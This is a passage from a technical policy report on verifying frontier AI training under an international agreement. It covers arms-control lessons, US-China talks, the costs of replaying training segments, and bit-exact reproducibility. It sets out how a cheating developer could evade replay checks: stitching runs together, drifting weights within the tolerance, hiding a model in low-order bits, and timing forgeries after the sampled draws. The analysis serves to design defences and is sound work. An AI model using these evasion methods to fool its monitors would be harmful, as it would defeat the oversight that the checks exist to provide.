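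All of this assumes that both states want an agreement. Daley thinks they might if neither expects a small lead to last. If a state believed that being first would give it a permanent advantage, it would have no reason to warn anyone, and verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint".

### Two kinds of nuclear inspection

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon reach a similar conclusion from experience with nuclear weapons policy. They acknowledge that the available technology limited nuclear verification, but write that the primary obstacles were political, both at home and abroad. They expect the same to be true of AI.

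They also complain that AI writers often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA works inside a state to check that nobody is diverting enough civilian nuclear material for a weapon. Arms-control verification takes place between states and has no standard form, because the states negotiate a protocol to check whatever limits they have agreed on. The INF Treaty involved very intrusive inspections, while the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works entirely from a distance.

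Much of the writing on replay borrows from the IAEA, including Shavit's comparison with uranium and estimate of how many inspectors replay would need. The IAEA is a useful model for practical matters such as random sampling and tamper checks, but it is more misleading about the politics. An agreement between the United States and China would be arms control, and the two rivals would first have to negotiate what counts as a violation, how much each side may see and what happens after a failed check.

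Panda and McKeon also advise against planning for the worst case, which is roughly what Cankaya's pessimistic threat model does. Such a model is a sensible way to test a design, but making it a condition for signing an agreement could rule out every design.

### Whether better tools could change the politics

Coe and Vaynman's own historical example suggests that better tools sometimes make a difference, which they would not if the obstacles were purely political. American and Soviet talks on freezing the number of nuclear missiles failed in 1964. The quite similar SALT I talks later succeeded because satellites had become good enough to count the missiles without inspectors.

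Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, apply this lesson to AI. They argue that states often turn down agreements they would otherwise like because they can't verify them, so better verification gives them more to negotiate about. The authors try to be pessimistic. They assume, for instance, that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for their most sensitive work. Their estimates for two kinds of agreement are especially relevant:

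| What the agreement would regulate | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

One of their schemes for data centres would combine special monitoring hardware with a separate data centre that both sides had inspected, where computations could run without revealing secrets. A replay cluster fits this description well.

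Harack and colleagues cite the INF Treaty as a case where new ways of verifying missiles made an agreement possible. The case only partly supports their claim. The sensor and the narrower inspections helped, but Coe and Vaynman found that the Soviet Union changed its mind largely because its political leaders had come to doubt their own generals. The leaders concluded that the military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and no American invention could have brought about that change.

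Cryptography may give AI negotiators a better tool than a missile sensor. An article in Lawfare describes how a state could run an agreed program on its secret data and show its rival only the result, along with proof that the right program had processed the right data. Daley accepts that such methods can limit what a check reveals. But research on minimal disclosure has so far demonstrated this for six narrow tasks, not for a whole inspection system that a hostile state is trying to penetrate. Even with such a proof, states would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should judge ambiguous evidence.

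American and Chinese researchers are at least willing to discuss verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, has American, Chinese and European authors. It examines how broad goals for AI could become concrete claims that someone can check, and discusses three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It also considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. The authors don't speak for their governments, and they describe the methods as varying in maturity.

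### Where governments stand

The official talks have not got nearly as far. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result. Washington initially published nothing equivalent, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, both governments confirmed the dialogue, along with a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are worded almost identically, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. In the quoted passages, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits but don't mention limits on training or ways to verify them.

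Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Daley would expect this reluctance from a state that thinks it is ahead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

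Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This promise concerns how armies use finished models, so replay could do little to verify it. Harack and colleagues expect such military uses to remain hard to verify even after years of work.

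Pressure for something more ambitious comes mostly from outside the two governments. In July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework could create demand for verification, but the United States had rejected global rules four days before his call.

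Governments' willingness to make an agreement can change quickly, which is a reason to work on replay before they want it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the general point that two rivals must be open to an agreement before it is worth asking how to enforce one, which could suggest that this work should wait. However, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to a summary by the New Books Network. Harack and colleagues' five years of preparation is longer than an American presidential term, so if engineers began only once both governments were interested, one of those governments might be gone before the tools were ready.

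## What replay costs

Training a leading AI model occupies thousands of chips for months. Repeating all of that work to check it would be prohibitively expensive, because a full re-run costs as much as the original, as Shavit noted in 2023. A reader of Cankaya's draft further argued that if monitoring makes computing much slower and more expensive for everyone, honest and dishonest developers alike will want to move their serious work to unmonitored computers.

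Supporters of replay respond that the verifier only has to repeat a small sample. Scher and Thiergart write that this takes "much less compute" than the original run, but they don't calculate how much. The amount depends mainly on how small a falsification the verifier wants to catch.

### How many segments to replay

Suppose the prover has falsified a share f of the segments in a run. If the verifier picks one at random, the chance that it is honest is 1 − f. If the verifier picks n segments from a very large number, the chance that all of them are honest is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of picking at least one false segment is therefore

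P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) derived the same formula for a system that lets scientists check each other's training runs, and their measurements roughly matched it. Their models had at most 500,000 weights, while a leading model may have a trillion or more. The counting works the same way at any size, but it doesn't show whether replay recognises a false segment equally well in a huge model.

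They also tried a check that needs less compute, which looks for anomalies in summary statistics from each training step without rerunning any training. It caught some kinds of tampering, but when a cheater fabricated a run by copying statistics from genuine training, only re-execution caught it, and none of the statistical methods they tested could tell it from an honest run.

If a 100-day training run is divided into 10,000 equal segments, each covers 14.4 minutes of training. The table shows how much of the run the verifier has to replay for a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment.

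| False segments | Replays needed | Share of the training compute | Time on the full cluster | Time on a cluster 1% the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 29 | 0.29% | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100 (1%) | 299 | 3% | 3 days | 299 days |
| 10 (0.1%) | about 2,600 | 26% | 26 days | 7 years |
| 1 (0.01%) | 9,500 | 95% | 95 days | 26 years |

The formula assumes independent picks, which is slightly wrong because a sensible verifier wouldn't replay the same segment twice. This hardly matters in the first two rows (the exact number for 1% is 294), but the last two rows need the exact calculation. With a single false segment, the chance of finding it is n divided by 10,000.

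So the objection holds for tiny falsifications but not for large ones. A verifier has to repeat nearly the whole run to catch every false segment.

There is a handy shortcut for the cases in between. A 95% chance of detection takes about 3/f replays, so as long as the falsified part is much longer than a segment,

share of the run to replay ≈ 3 × s / h

where s is the length of a segment and h is the total length of training that the prover has falsified. To catch one falsified day in segments of 14.4 minutes (a hundredth of a day), the verifier replays about 3% of the run. The run in the earlier examples had only 100 segments, and if 10 of those were false, the verifier would have to replay 25 of them, or a quarter of the run. Cutting the run into shorter segments makes replay much cheaper, but the prover then has to save more checkpoints. *OVIG* (2026), another scheme for replaying parts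 of a training run, treats segment length as a setting that trades finer checking against the cost of keeping evidence.

### How small a forgery could be useful

In a run of 10²⁴ operations, a 1% falsification covers 10²² operations, which is the point at which MIRI's draft treaty would start to supervise a run. A prover may not need to falsify even that much. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which the prover joins parts of different training runs and declares them as one. For example, a prover could secretly train a model on forbidden data, then declare a harmless run that jumps to the secret model's weights in segment 5,000. Every other segment would replay correctly, so 299 replays would give the verifier only a 3% chance of finding the join.

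A better answer to this than more sampling is to run tests that take little compute on every segment, as Baker and colleagues recommend. One such test checks whether the weights ever change abruptly. Two separately trained models usually have very different weights, so a jump from one to the other would be far larger than the change in a normal segment. The prover could try to hide the jump by spreading it over many segments, but that would create many false segments and make the verifier much more likely to replay one. The 3% figure depends on every useful forgery either showing up in these tests or involving enough segments for sampling to catch it, which nobody has proved.

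The verifier also has to decide whether to sample from each run separately or from all runs together. Cankaya correctly points out that the number of checks needed doesn't grow with the amount of computing under supervision. If 300 random checks all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the records are false, whether there are 10,000 records or 10 million. But 1% of a larger total is a larger forgery. Suppose a state declares 50 runs like the one in the example, and the verifier draws 299 segments from all of them together. One per cent of those 500,000 segments is 5,000, or half of a run. To catch a 1% forgery in any particular run with the same confidence, the verifier needs 299 replays for that run, so the total number of replays rises in proportion to the number of runs.

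Cankaya's figures also assume that a check always reveals a flaw if there is one. If replaying a false segment exposes it with probability d, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − d × f)ⁿ

If d is 50%, the verifier needs 598 replays instead of 299 to catch a 1% forgery. Nobody knows the value of d for a frontier model when the forger is determined.

Deterrence may not require a 95% chance of detection. With 100 replays, the chance of catching a 1% forgery is 63%, and replay takes 1% of the training compute instead of 3%. A government with a lot to lose might well not cheat if it had only a 37% chance of going undetected.

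### How long the checks would take

The delay could be a bigger problem than the amount of computing. The cluster that did the training could repeat 299 segments in three days, but the verifier wants a separate, secured cluster, which will probably be much smaller. On one with a hundredth of the capacity, each 14.4-minute segment takes a full day. The general formula for this run is

days of replay = 0.01 × n × k / r

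Here r is the replay cluster's capacity as a fraction of the original cluster's, and k is how many times as much computing a segment takes to replay as it took to run. If k is 1 and r is 0.01, 299 replays take 299 days.

Replay may well be less efficient than the original training. Developers tune their code to one type of chip, and a verifier may distrust that chip because the other side designed or made it. Cankaya has shown, for a small language model, that software on ordinary processors can imitate the exact arithmetic of an AI chip, but wrote the program as a proof of concept without trying to make it fast. If k were 10, the 299 replays would take more than eight years, and even the 29 replays for a 10% forgery would take 290 days. The value of 10 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured k for frontier training.

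Cankaya proposes getting round the problem by using the fast chips without trusting them. A small, simple device that the verifier trusts would give the fast chips the starting point and the instructions, but not the prover's claimed result. The device would then compare the chips' output with that result. Compromised chips could not fake a match because they would not have access to the claimed result. If this works for training, k could be close to 1.

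With zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a secret computation was done correctly, the verifier would not need to put its own computers in the room. But producing these proofs is far slower than rerunning the computation. Proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip, according to figures Cankaya cites. By a rough estimate, the same chip could do the pass itself in less than half a second. A training step involves more work than this pass, which was inference.

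Each segment starts from its own checkpoint, so the verifier can replay segments on several clusters at once and finish sooner, but the total work stays the same. If a developer starts a new run as soon as the last one ends, it creates 299 days of work for the small cluster every 100 days. To keep up, the replay cluster would need about 3% of the original cluster's capacity, or 30% if k is 10.

The verifier could accept a delay after a single run, since a government may still fear exposure a year later. But even Cankaya, who favours checking after the fact, notes that deterrence works only if the consequences arrive in time. If the verifier had a cluster of 1%, a cheating developer could use its forbidden model for most of a year before the check finished.

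### Storing 10,000 checkpoints

A checkpoint has to include the weights and the running averages of past steps, and common training methods keep two of these averages for every weight. If the weight and both averages take up 4 bytes each, a checkpoint needs 12 bytes per weight, or 12 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. The 10,000 checkpoints would then take up 120,000 terabytes. Developers would normally keep far fewer checkpoints.

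Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 price of $90 for a 2-terabyte solid-state drive, which puts the drives for the whole run at $5.4 million. xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre with 200,000 chips, cost about $9.3 billion, according to an Epoch AI estimate used in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. The drives would add about 0.06% to that. This leaves out servers, spare copies and electricity, and drive prices may have changed since 2024. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, at $54 million, it would add only about 0.6%.

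The training text takes up little storage compared with the checkpoints. A hundred trillion tokens take up about 200 terabytes, the same as 17 checkpoints. Reinforcement learning adds to this all the attempts the model generates during training.

The prover can also store much less by deleting checkpoints during training. In a scheme by Nguyen and colleagues, the prover commits to its checkpoints after each pass through the data. A random draw then selects the segments the verifier will check, and the prover can delete the other checkpoints. In their experiments, this reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. If the prover in the 100-day example did this once a day, it would hold one day's checkpoints plus those at either end of the 299 chosen segments, which is about 8.4 petabytes, or a fourteenth of the original total.

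Deleting checkpoints has two disadvantages. First, the verifier can't recheck the run in three years with better software, which is one of the main attractions of Cankaya's design, or widen the search if a chosen segment fails. Second, a prover might exploit the daily draws. If it knows there will be exactly 299, it can safely falsify the rest of the run after the last one. The detection formula holds only if the prover can't learn in advance which segments are safe. The verifier could prevent this by giving every segment the same independent 3% chance of selection, so the prover never knows how many draws remain.

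Shavit lists another cost, which is the time that training stops while the computers save a checkpoint. If every save interrupts the run for p seconds, a run of T seconds with K segments has a total overhead of roughly

n × k / K + p × K / T

The first term is the overhead from replay, which falls as the segments get shorter. The second is the overhead from interruptions, which rises. With 299 replays, 10,000 segments, k equal to 1 and ten-second interruptions, the total overhead is about 4%, and interruptions account for more than a quarter of it. If saving a checkpoint interrupted training for only one second, the developer could use 50,000 segments and reduce the total to about 1.2%, although storing every checkpoint would then cost five times as much.

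One second is probably achievable. The computers can copy the checkpoint into ordinary server memory, then send it to storage while training continues. If 20,000 chips share a 12-terabyte checkpoint, each has only 0.6 gigabytes to copy. Moving a checkpoint to storage every 14.4 minutes requires about 14 gigabytes a second, a small load for a large data centre.

The low-compute tests for glued runs would also need to read all of these checkpoints. At an assumed 100 gigabytes a second, reading 120 petabytes takes about two weeks. This is slow but doesn't need AI chips. If the prover deletes checkpoints every day, it has to run these tests every day too, before each deletion.

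### The price of network taps

Cankaya's design also needs network taps to connect the prover's records to what the chips actually did. The price of the taps depends heavily on where they are installed.

The equipment needed at the edge of a data centre costs very little compared with the data centre itself. A group of 256 Nvidia H100 chips answering requests at full capacity sends out about 385,000 tokens a second. With the formatting around each token, that is less than one gigabit a second, which a cheap network card can handle. For 200,000 chips, the traffic is about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya allows for 100 times as much, in case other traffic is heavier than expected, and still needs only about 150 reprogrammable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each. The total is $885,000, or about 0.01% of the cost of Colossus 1, and it would be far less without the hundredfold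 allowance.

Those figures are for inference. For training, taps around the edge of the whole cluster could record what enters and leaves. But the 10,000 checkpoints would normally stay inside, so the verifier's only evidence of when they existed would be the prover's own commitments. Independent evidence would have to come from taps inside the cluster, where there is far more traffic.

Taps could go on the links between the chips and the storage system, which carry training data and checkpoints. Cankaya estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $60,000 for each group of 256 chips. Such a group costs about $12 million, so the equipment would add 0.3% to 0.5%. In data centres whose optical links are unsuitable for tapping, replacing one set of transceivers would add about another 0.3%.

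Traffic between the chips is much heavier still. During training, a single group of 256 chips can exchange about 205 terabits a second with the other groups. Baker and colleagues calculate that recording everything at one tap would fill a 1-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. Cankaya would therefore put a splitter on every fibre but record only one fibre at a time, chosen at random by an optical switch. This would capture about 0.01% of the traffic. That could be enough, because even one piece of a gradient is practically unique, the verifier can check whether replay produces the same piece, and the prover can't predict which piece the switch will capture.

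Cankaya puts the cost of tapping links between groups at about 0.2% of the data centre's cost, rising to as much as 1.5% for links closer to the chips. That is roughly 20 to 150 times the cost of tapping the edge, and it yields only a sample. The estimate leaves out the copper cables within some racks. A passive splitter can tap glass fibre, but a tap on copper has to read and retransmit the signal electronically, which Cankaya expects to be expensive and to require help from the manufacturers. As manufacturers connect more chips with copper, passive taps will cover less of the training.

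These prices cover only parts, not the guards, cameras or other physical security that would stop a prover from running a cable around the taps.

### The total against the targets

Cankaya's targets are for the network taps to cost less than 5% of the computers they monitor and for the whole verification system to cost less than 10%, though ideally each would cost less than 1%. Shavit gives no limit but expects developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. Shavit also says the history of arms control suggests that very strict verification can make states less likely to comply.

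The next table totals the costs for a data centre like Colossus 1 that trains trillion-parameter models continuously. The replay computers are large enough to keep up.

| Share of the data centre's cost | Catch a 10% forgery, taps at the edge only | Catch a 1% forgery, taps everywhere | The same, if replay takes ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay computers | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
| Checkpoint storage | 0.06% | 0.06–0.6% | 0.06–0.6% |
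| Network taps | 0.01% | 0.5–2.3% | 0.5–2.3% |
| Total | about 0.4% | about 4–6% | about 31–33% |

On these figures, the claim that the overhead of verification could be below 10% looks sound if replay runs at close to the original speed and the verifier can ignore forgeries smaller than 1%, apart from those that the low-compute tests catch. Even if replay took twice as much computing as the training it repeats, the total would still be below 10%.

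The 1% target is much harder to meet. The setup in the first column meets it, but gives a prover a fair chance of falsifying several days of a 100-day run without being caught. To catch forgeries of 1% of a run while staying under the target, a verifier would need much shorter segments, very quick saves and few taps inside the building. That seems possible on paper, but it would leave almost no room for physical security or for any slowdown from making the software deterministic, which alone could use up the whole 1%.

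The cost in the last column is more than 30%, which misses both targets, and almost all of it comes from the slow replay. Governments might accept even this if their alternative was to ban large training runs altogether. Cankaya thinks avoiding a catastrophe would be worth paying a huge amount, and wants a cheap system mainly because governments and companies are more likely to accept one.

The least certain number in the calculation is therefore k, the extra computing that replay needs. The engineering firm amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia's H200 chips, which should help test the hardware estimates. But the pilot uses DiFR, a method for checking inference, so it won't measure the extra computing needed to replay a frontier training run.

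## Whether a training step can be reproduced exactly

All these cost estimates assume that rerunning an honest segment produces the weights the prover recorded. With ordinary training software it may not, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions.

### Where the differences come from

A 32-bit number has room for about seven significant digits. In this arithmetic,

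(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 0

The computer follows the rules of floating-point arithmetic correctly in both lines. The bracket in the second line should equal −99,999,999, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so the computer rounds it to −10⁸ and the 1 is lost.

Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result is a sum of thousands of products. An AI chip divides each sum among many small processors and then combines their partial sums. Any change in how the chip divides or combines them can change the last digits of the answer.

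Developers accept coarser rounding to save time and memory. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, a gap 65,536 times as wide as in the standard 32-bit format. Chips often add in 32 bits and then round the total to 16. This removes most tiny differences, but occasionally two almost equal totals fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and a difference in the last digit of the 32-bit totals becomes 65,536 times as large.

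Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, distinguishes true randomness from results that merely depend on the circumstances. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who built a debugging system for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, make a similar distinction for training in *OpGuard*. The table lists the main causes of changes in the order of addition. A kernel here is a small program that performs one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication.

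| What varies | How it changes the order | What the parties can do |
|---|---|---|
| Timing inside the chip | With "atomic" additions, processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish | Avoid atomic additions |
| Batch size | The software picks a different kernel, or divides the sums differently | Record the batch size, or use kernels that ignore it |
| Software version | A new library may contain or choose different kernels | Record the version and keep a copy |
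| Division of work among chips | The chips combine their partial sums in a different pattern | Fix the pattern and record it |
| Chip model | The matrix circuits add products in groups of a different size | Use the same model, or imitate it |

Only atomic additions are truly random, because their order depends on memory delays, clock speed and the chip's temperature. If everything else in the table stays fixed, the other operations give the same bits every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, shows this with a test in which a chip multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got identical results each time.

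Changing the software version can make a large difference, though. Cankaya ran a 7-billion-weight model on the same type of chip with versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and the model's internal values differed by 1–5%. Nvidia had changed the selection of kernels between those versions. A verifier who used the wrong version could therefore easily mistake an honest computation for a false one. But versions 12.8 and 12.9 gave identical bits in all 29 layers that Cankaya sampled, because that update left the relevant kernels unchanged.

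### How small differences grow

In training, each step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so a difference carries over. Call the difference between two executions after t steps δₜ. For the simple gradient step described at the start, it changes roughly like this:

δₜ₊₁ ≈ δₜ − ηHₜδₜ + rₜ

Here Hₜ describes how the gradient changes when the weights change, and rₜ is the new rounding difference from this step. The middle term can shrink or enlarge the old difference, depending on how the model's error varies around the current weights. If, for illustration, it enlarged the difference by 1% a step, the difference would grow by about 10% over ten steps and 21,000-fold over a thousand. Another advantage of short segments is therefore that the differences have less time to grow.

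An incident at ByteDance shows how differences spread through a real run. More than a thousand chips were training a model that handles images and text, and its error matched that of a correct run exactly up to step 3,080. At step 3,081 the two errors, both about 4.5, differed by 0.00001. A faulty kernel had changed a few rows of numbers on a single chip. According to Zhou and colleagues, most of the chips held wrong numbers by the time the error had visibly drifted, and expert developers searched for the cause for five days without finding it. Although this was a programming fault, rounding differences pass from chip to chip in the same way.

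### A tolerance or an exact match

The simplest remedy is to allow a tolerance ε in the replay test, which lets the prover train as it likes. But ε is hard to choose, because it has to be large enough to accept rounding differences from honest training and too small to allow a useful forgery.

Zhou and colleagues found tolerances unreliable even for honest developers looking for their own mistakes. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a model's raw outputs, but the same difference in its measure of error may be a sign of a serious bug. A wider tolerance causes fewer false alarms but hides more small, systematic errors, and a forger would deliberately look for changes small enough to fit within it.

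A tolerance of ε could leave a dishonest prover quite a lot of room to alter the weights. Replay starts each segment from the prover's own checkpoint, so an error in one segment doesn't count against the next. A prover could move the weights by just under ε in the same direction in every segment, and every segment would pass. Over 10,000 segments, these changes would add up to almost 10,000ε if training neither enlarges nor undoes them. Unintentional errors of the same size in random directions would typically add up to only about 100ε.

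The prover could also hide data in the digits that the verifier ignores. If the tolerance left one bit of each weight free, a checkpoint with a trillion weights could hide 125 gigabytes, enough for a second model with about 60 billion 16-bit weights. Network taps would record the checkpoint leaving the building, but replay would not reveal the hidden data. Cankaya warns about hidden messages of this kind in fully monitored traffic, and points out that statistical checks can limit their size but can't rule them out.

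None of this is possible if the match must be exact. The replay cluster hashes the weights it computed and checks whether the hash equals the prover's commitment. If a single bit is wrong, the hashes differ. The cluster compares a few dozen bytes instead of two 12-terabyte checkpoints, and the parties don't have to negotiate a tolerance.

Requiring an exact match also lets the verifier use rounding errors as evidence. A prover that misreported its chip model, or secretly added its own examples to a batch, would often get different last digits. Cankaya therefore suggests that the verifier might sometimes prefer ordinary kernels to ones whose results don't depend on batch size, which would remove a clue. But in Cankaya's tests, batches of four and five sometimes gave the same bits, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading texts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

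If a replay must match exactly, even a harmless slip causes a mismatch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) proposes a compromise for open-source AI. Developers would aim for identical bits and, where that wasn't feasible, declare in advance how large a difference was acceptable and which statistical test would decide. A replay agreement could do the same, but a forger would then concentrate on the parts with a tolerance, so it would be safer to allow a tolerance for a few operations than for whole checkpoints.

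### Early attempts at exact replay

Researchers had made training repeatable before they thought of using it to verify treaties. Hatta reports that Chen and colleagues recorded the random choices made during training, replaced the kernels whose results varied, and reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that gave exactly the same training results on three different models of Nvidia chip, in 32-bit precision. The trainer computes in higher precision than it needs and then rounds, so that two chips with slightly different results nearly always round to the same number. For values close to a rounding boundary, the trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor follows the log. The largest network tested was a version of GPT-2 with 117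 million weights. The extra precision would be expensive in a frontier run.

The company Gensyn took another approach with Verde, a 2025 protocol for people who hire strangers' computers. Its software performs additions in the same order on every type of chip. If two computers still get different results, Verde narrows the dispute to a single operation, which a referee can repeat. A replay agreement could use the same narrowing procedure so that the verifier wouldn't have to judge a whole segment at once.

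### What the tests on inference show

Most of the recent evidence is about inference. Cankaya ran models from several developers on rented Nvidia chips, with unmodified software and no special settings for repeatability. The outputs were identical bit for bit as long as the chip model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work stayed the same. Two chips of the same model in different companies' data centres also produced identical outputs. The exceptions were a few models with weights compressed to 4- or 8-bit whole numbers. Cankaya traced the differences to kernels that used atomic additions, and one of the affected models became repeatable with a different kernel.

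If the developer records these conditions, the verifier can repeat the computation and the developer loses no speed. During inference, only the batch size keeps changing, as customers' requests come and go, so the developer needs to record just one whole number each time the model runs.

Other engineers want a request to get the same answer whatever the batch size, which slows the model down. Thinking Machines published kernels that do this in 2025, and in a test all 1,000 repetitions of a prompt gave identical outputs. LMSYS soon built the kernels into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, and reduced the overhead from 61.5% to 34.35% (*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

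The overhead of making results repeatable depends heavily on the test. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGLang's normal mode produced 931 tokens a second with eleven requests running at once. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. On the chip used in the paper, the matrix-multiplication kernel from Thinking Machines was 63% slower than Nvidia's own. *LLM-42* proposes generating text at full speed, then recomputing short stretches in a fixed way and discarding any tokens that differ.

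*DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) presents a faster solution. Many fast kernels already give the same bits for every batch size, and the results vary only because the software switches between kernels as the batch size changes. Detent identifies which choices have to stay fixed and finds fast settings for them in advance. On four Nvidia H100 chips, with models of 30 and 70 billion weights, it was only slightly slower than normal software.

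| Tests of inference | Extra time for repeatable results |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels, 2025 | 61.5% |
| The same kernels in SGLang, 2025 (LMSYS) | 34% |
| SGLang with one repeatable request in eleven, January 2026 (Gond and colleagues) | 124% |
| Built-in repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, November 2026 (Xin and colleagues) | 67–930% |
| Detent, November 2026 (Xin and colleagues) | 4–17% |

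The tests used different models and workloads, so the rows don't show a clear trend. But the last two rows come from the same experiments, and they suggest that most of the earlier overhead came from crude software rather than from repeatability itself.

The built-in modes don't always work, either. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested those of SGLang and vLLM, another popular program for running models, by varying the batch, cutting the input into different pieces, and reusing stored intermediate results. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, three of the four configurations matched every time. With a smaller model, Gemma3-4B, all four failed in every category of test. In both of vLLM's configurations, none of the 90 comparisons matched when the input was cut up differently. The paper's own program, also called Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons but was slower than the standard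 modes. The paper also gives a mathematical proof that the program's design produces repeatable results, under stated assumptions about the software beneath it.

A verifier therefore can't rely on a setting named "deterministic". But Qin and colleagues tested for more than replay needs, because they deliberately changed how the computer did the work. If the prover has recorded the batches and how the software divided them, the replay cluster can do the work in the same way.

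### What is known about training

Training is harder to repeat than inference in one respect and easier in another. Inference needs only the forward pass, in which the model turns an input into an output. Training also needs the backward pass, which computes the gradient and still commonly uses atomic additions. Cankaya points to them in the backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a popular set of kernels, though these kernels also have a repeatable option.

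A training run, on the other hand, doesn't receive unexpected requests. In pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, the developer chooses the batches in advance and the computer performs much the same operations at every step. Because the batch size is known, the prover doesn't need kernels that give the same results at any batch size. Most of the overheads in the table come from that requirement, so replaying pre-training would avoid them. Reinforcement learning is different because it involves large amounts of inference with changing batches.

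Zhou and colleagues report that by 2022 Google had designed the training of PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, so that resuming from any checkpoint gave exactly the same bits. Replaying a segment is almost the same task. Google achieved this by controlling the whole hardware and software system, which Zhou and colleagues describe as rare elsewhere.

DeepSeek (2026) built repeatable kernels for DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion weights, so that training and inference would produce the same bits. It replaced atomic additions in the backward pass by giving each group of processors on a chip its own place to store partial sums, then adding these in a fixed order. For operations in which several chips send numbers to the same place, it fixed the numbers' positions in advance.

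DeepSeek reports "minimal performance overhead" but doesn't give an overall number. It gives more detail for some kernels. For example, its replacement for Nvidia's matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual fast method in most major cases. This is good evidence that training can be made repeatable at close to frontier scale without slowing it much. The evidence would be stronger if DeepSeek had published the speed of a whole training run with and without these kernels, or let outsiders repeat a segment.

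People who expect replay to take little extra compute have also cited an overhead of 5% for Thinking Machines' production training. The figure comes from *Interaction Models*, the company's announcement of a model with 276 billion weights. The company reports that its batch-invariant kernels reduce overall performance by less than 5%. For a while they made the system faster, because the new communication kernels had less delay.

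The company used these kernels to make the program that trains the model agree with the one that generates text from it, which only requires identical forward passes. In its announcement, the company doesn't mention repeating a stretch of training and getting the same weights, which would also require a repeatable backward pass. The 5% is therefore encouraging evidence about part of the problem, but it doesn't measure the overhead of replayable training.

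The same distinction applies to several results from reinforcement learning. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a small run with a 1.7-billion-weight model in which the training and generating programs gave exactly the same results. Detent achieved this with larger models. Xin and colleagues could also repeat the generated attempts bit for bit, and a whole step of reinforcement learning took at most 18% longer than usual.

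ByteDance's use of OpGuard is closer to what a verifier would do. OpGuard computes a short fingerprint of the inputs and outputs of each major operation in a training run, then compares the fingerprints with those of a second run to find the first operation where they differ. With modest care, Zhou and colleagues could match runs whose code was several revisions apart, and even runs that used different training frameworks, although they had expected few runs to be comparable. Over eight months at the company, OpGuard helped diagnose 20 bugs and cut the time needed for diagnosis from days to minutes.

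To get exact matches, researchers fix the random seeds, the order of the data, the choice of kernels and the pattern in which chips combine their sums. When a run starts from a checkpoint, they also restore the state of the random-number generators and the position in the data. A prover would have to declare all of this anyway.

The fingerprints could help a verifier find where an honest replay went wrong. OpGuard computes them with a simple XOR, which is good at detecting accidental errors, but a forger could easily construct different numbers with the same fingerprint. A treaty would therefore need a cryptographic hash, which takes longer to compute.

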